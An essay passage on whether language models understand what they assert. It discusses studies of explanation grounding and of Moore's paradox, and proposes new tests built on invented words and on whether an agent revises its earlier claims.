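In logic, the tester can check every step, but a model's explanation of why something worked may be harder to check. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares three properties that people tend to expect together. An explanation is coherent if its parts fit together, and grounded if the cause it names matches the measurable changes. An agent is competent if its actions improve the result.

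He gave language models two kinds of engineering task. In the first, the models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, where much of what determines speed is hidden. In the second, they tuned the settings that control how a machine-learning system trains, where the effects are easier to see. On the compiler task, the models' actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations. On the tuning task, the explanations did better by 30 points. The gap between actions and explanations therefore differed by 61 points across the two tasks, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 33.1 to 91.3.

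The explanations were coherent in both cases. If a model's explanations are equally coherent whether or not they name the right cause, their coherence gives no reason to believe them. Chacón Sartori's conclusion that coherence hides the difference seems justified for these two tasks. But the tasks differ in many ways besides how much a model can observe, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

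On the compiler task, the models failed to understand the subject rather than their own sentences. An engineer who wrongly credits a program's speedup to better use of memory understands what she is saying but is mistaken about the cause. Failure on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand its assertions. Success at both explaining and acting would be better evidence that it does, because the model would then be using the claim "this setting saves memory" to help decide what to do about memory. Confirming that the explanation was the reason for the action would require a further test, like the ones that altered a model's written reasoning.

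### Sentences that nobody can sensibly assert

An agent that treats its assertions as commitments should also notice when a consistent sentence would be absurd to assert. G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without our knowing. The sentence is odd to say because a person who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it.

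Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. Each model judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she said things like these:

- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
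- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

Across 200 such sets, the models accepted the first kind most often and the third least often, as people do. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception when it reasoned before answering. Rewording the middle sentence made little difference for most models.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the same words in a different situation. A teacher has asked Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet aloud and add a comment of her own. If the worksheet says "The side gate is closed", Robin can sensibly read it out and add that she doesn't believe it. The models accepted this combination 53 percentage points more often in the new situation when they reasoned first, and 40 points more often when they didn't. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without it. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which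 wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. So most of the effect depended on whether Robin was reading the sentence or asserting it.

This result is impressive, but a further experiment makes it less clear how the models achieved it. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say certain sentences in each of 12 situations. Separately, it rated how likely she was to have been in each situation, given what she said. The two sets of ratings should be consistent, since working out why someone said something involves asking when she would say it.

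The models' answers often didn't fit together. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models judged that she would say it isn't safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when they were told that she *had* said this, many of the same models concluded that she had seen the evidence but couldn't believe it. Such mismatches were more frequent when the models reasoned first. With reasoning, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own ratings of Robin should have ruled out, depending on the model family, compared with between 2% and 34% without it.

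The mismatch is a reason to doubt that the models reach their judgements by thinking about what Robin would say, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand the sentence. When people hear a very strange remark, they look for the least unlikely explanation, and may settle on a situation in which they would not have expected the remark. Zheng and colleagues also had to convert ratings into a yes or no for each situation, and they ran this part of the study only on models, so we don't know how well people's answers would fit together.

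Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models remember the paradox and apply a rule about it. Moore's name appears in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen family and Claude Haiku 5.5. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, but philosophers have been publishing on this paradox for more than eighty years, and the models have very probably learned something from that work.

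### Harder tests to pass without understanding

A better test would use material that no agent can have encountered before. A tester might invent the word "half-shut" for a bridge that is closed to vehicles in only one direction, then ask whether a bus that crosses a half-shut bridge in the morning can return the same way, and whether the closure affects pedestrians. A harder question is what to call a one-way bridge that is closed in its only direction. The definition seems to make it half-shut, but anyone who grasps the point of the word will see that no vehicle can cross, and may suggest changing the definition. The ledger could store the definition and apply it to cases its designer had foreseen, but it couldn't recognize this problem or suggest a change.

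Like the potemkin study, the example also tests whether the agent can apply a definition, but here the agent can't rely on examples in its training data. Using several new words would make lucky guesses less likely. The tester should give people the same questions, because a model's failure doesn't show much if many people fail too.

The tester could also check whether the agent revises its claims without being asked. When Muhammad asked Claude to reconsider its view of AI companions, the request itself suggested that some revision might be appropriate. Suppose instead that an agent has said that the bus returns over the bridge at five. While talking about roadworks, the tester mentions that the bridge has been open only to outbound traffic since noon. Ten minutes later she asks when the bus will be back in town. An agent that understood the remark has reason to withdraw its earlier claim,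 or at least to ask whether there is another route.

If the agent still says five o'clock, it may only have forgotten the remark about the bridge. The tester can then repeat that remark without mentioning the bus. If the agent now corrects itself, it had probably just forgotten. If it repeats both statements and sees no conflict, it is more like the man who drove onto the closed bridge, and if it does this with many different claims, it becomes hard to believe that it is only forgetting.

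Before relying on tests like these, the tester should run them on programs that almost everyone agrees understand nothing, such as the ledger. If these programs often pass, the test is too easy. Suppose agents with understanding pass a combined test with probability 0.8 and agents without it with probability 0.05. A pass would then raise the probability of understanding from 0.2 to 0.8, since 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. The first test raised it only to 0.43, although agents with understanding were more likely to pass that one. The combined test does better only because agents without understanding are less likely to pass it. This advantage would not last if the questions became public, because developers could train their models on "half-shut" and the tester would have to invent another word.
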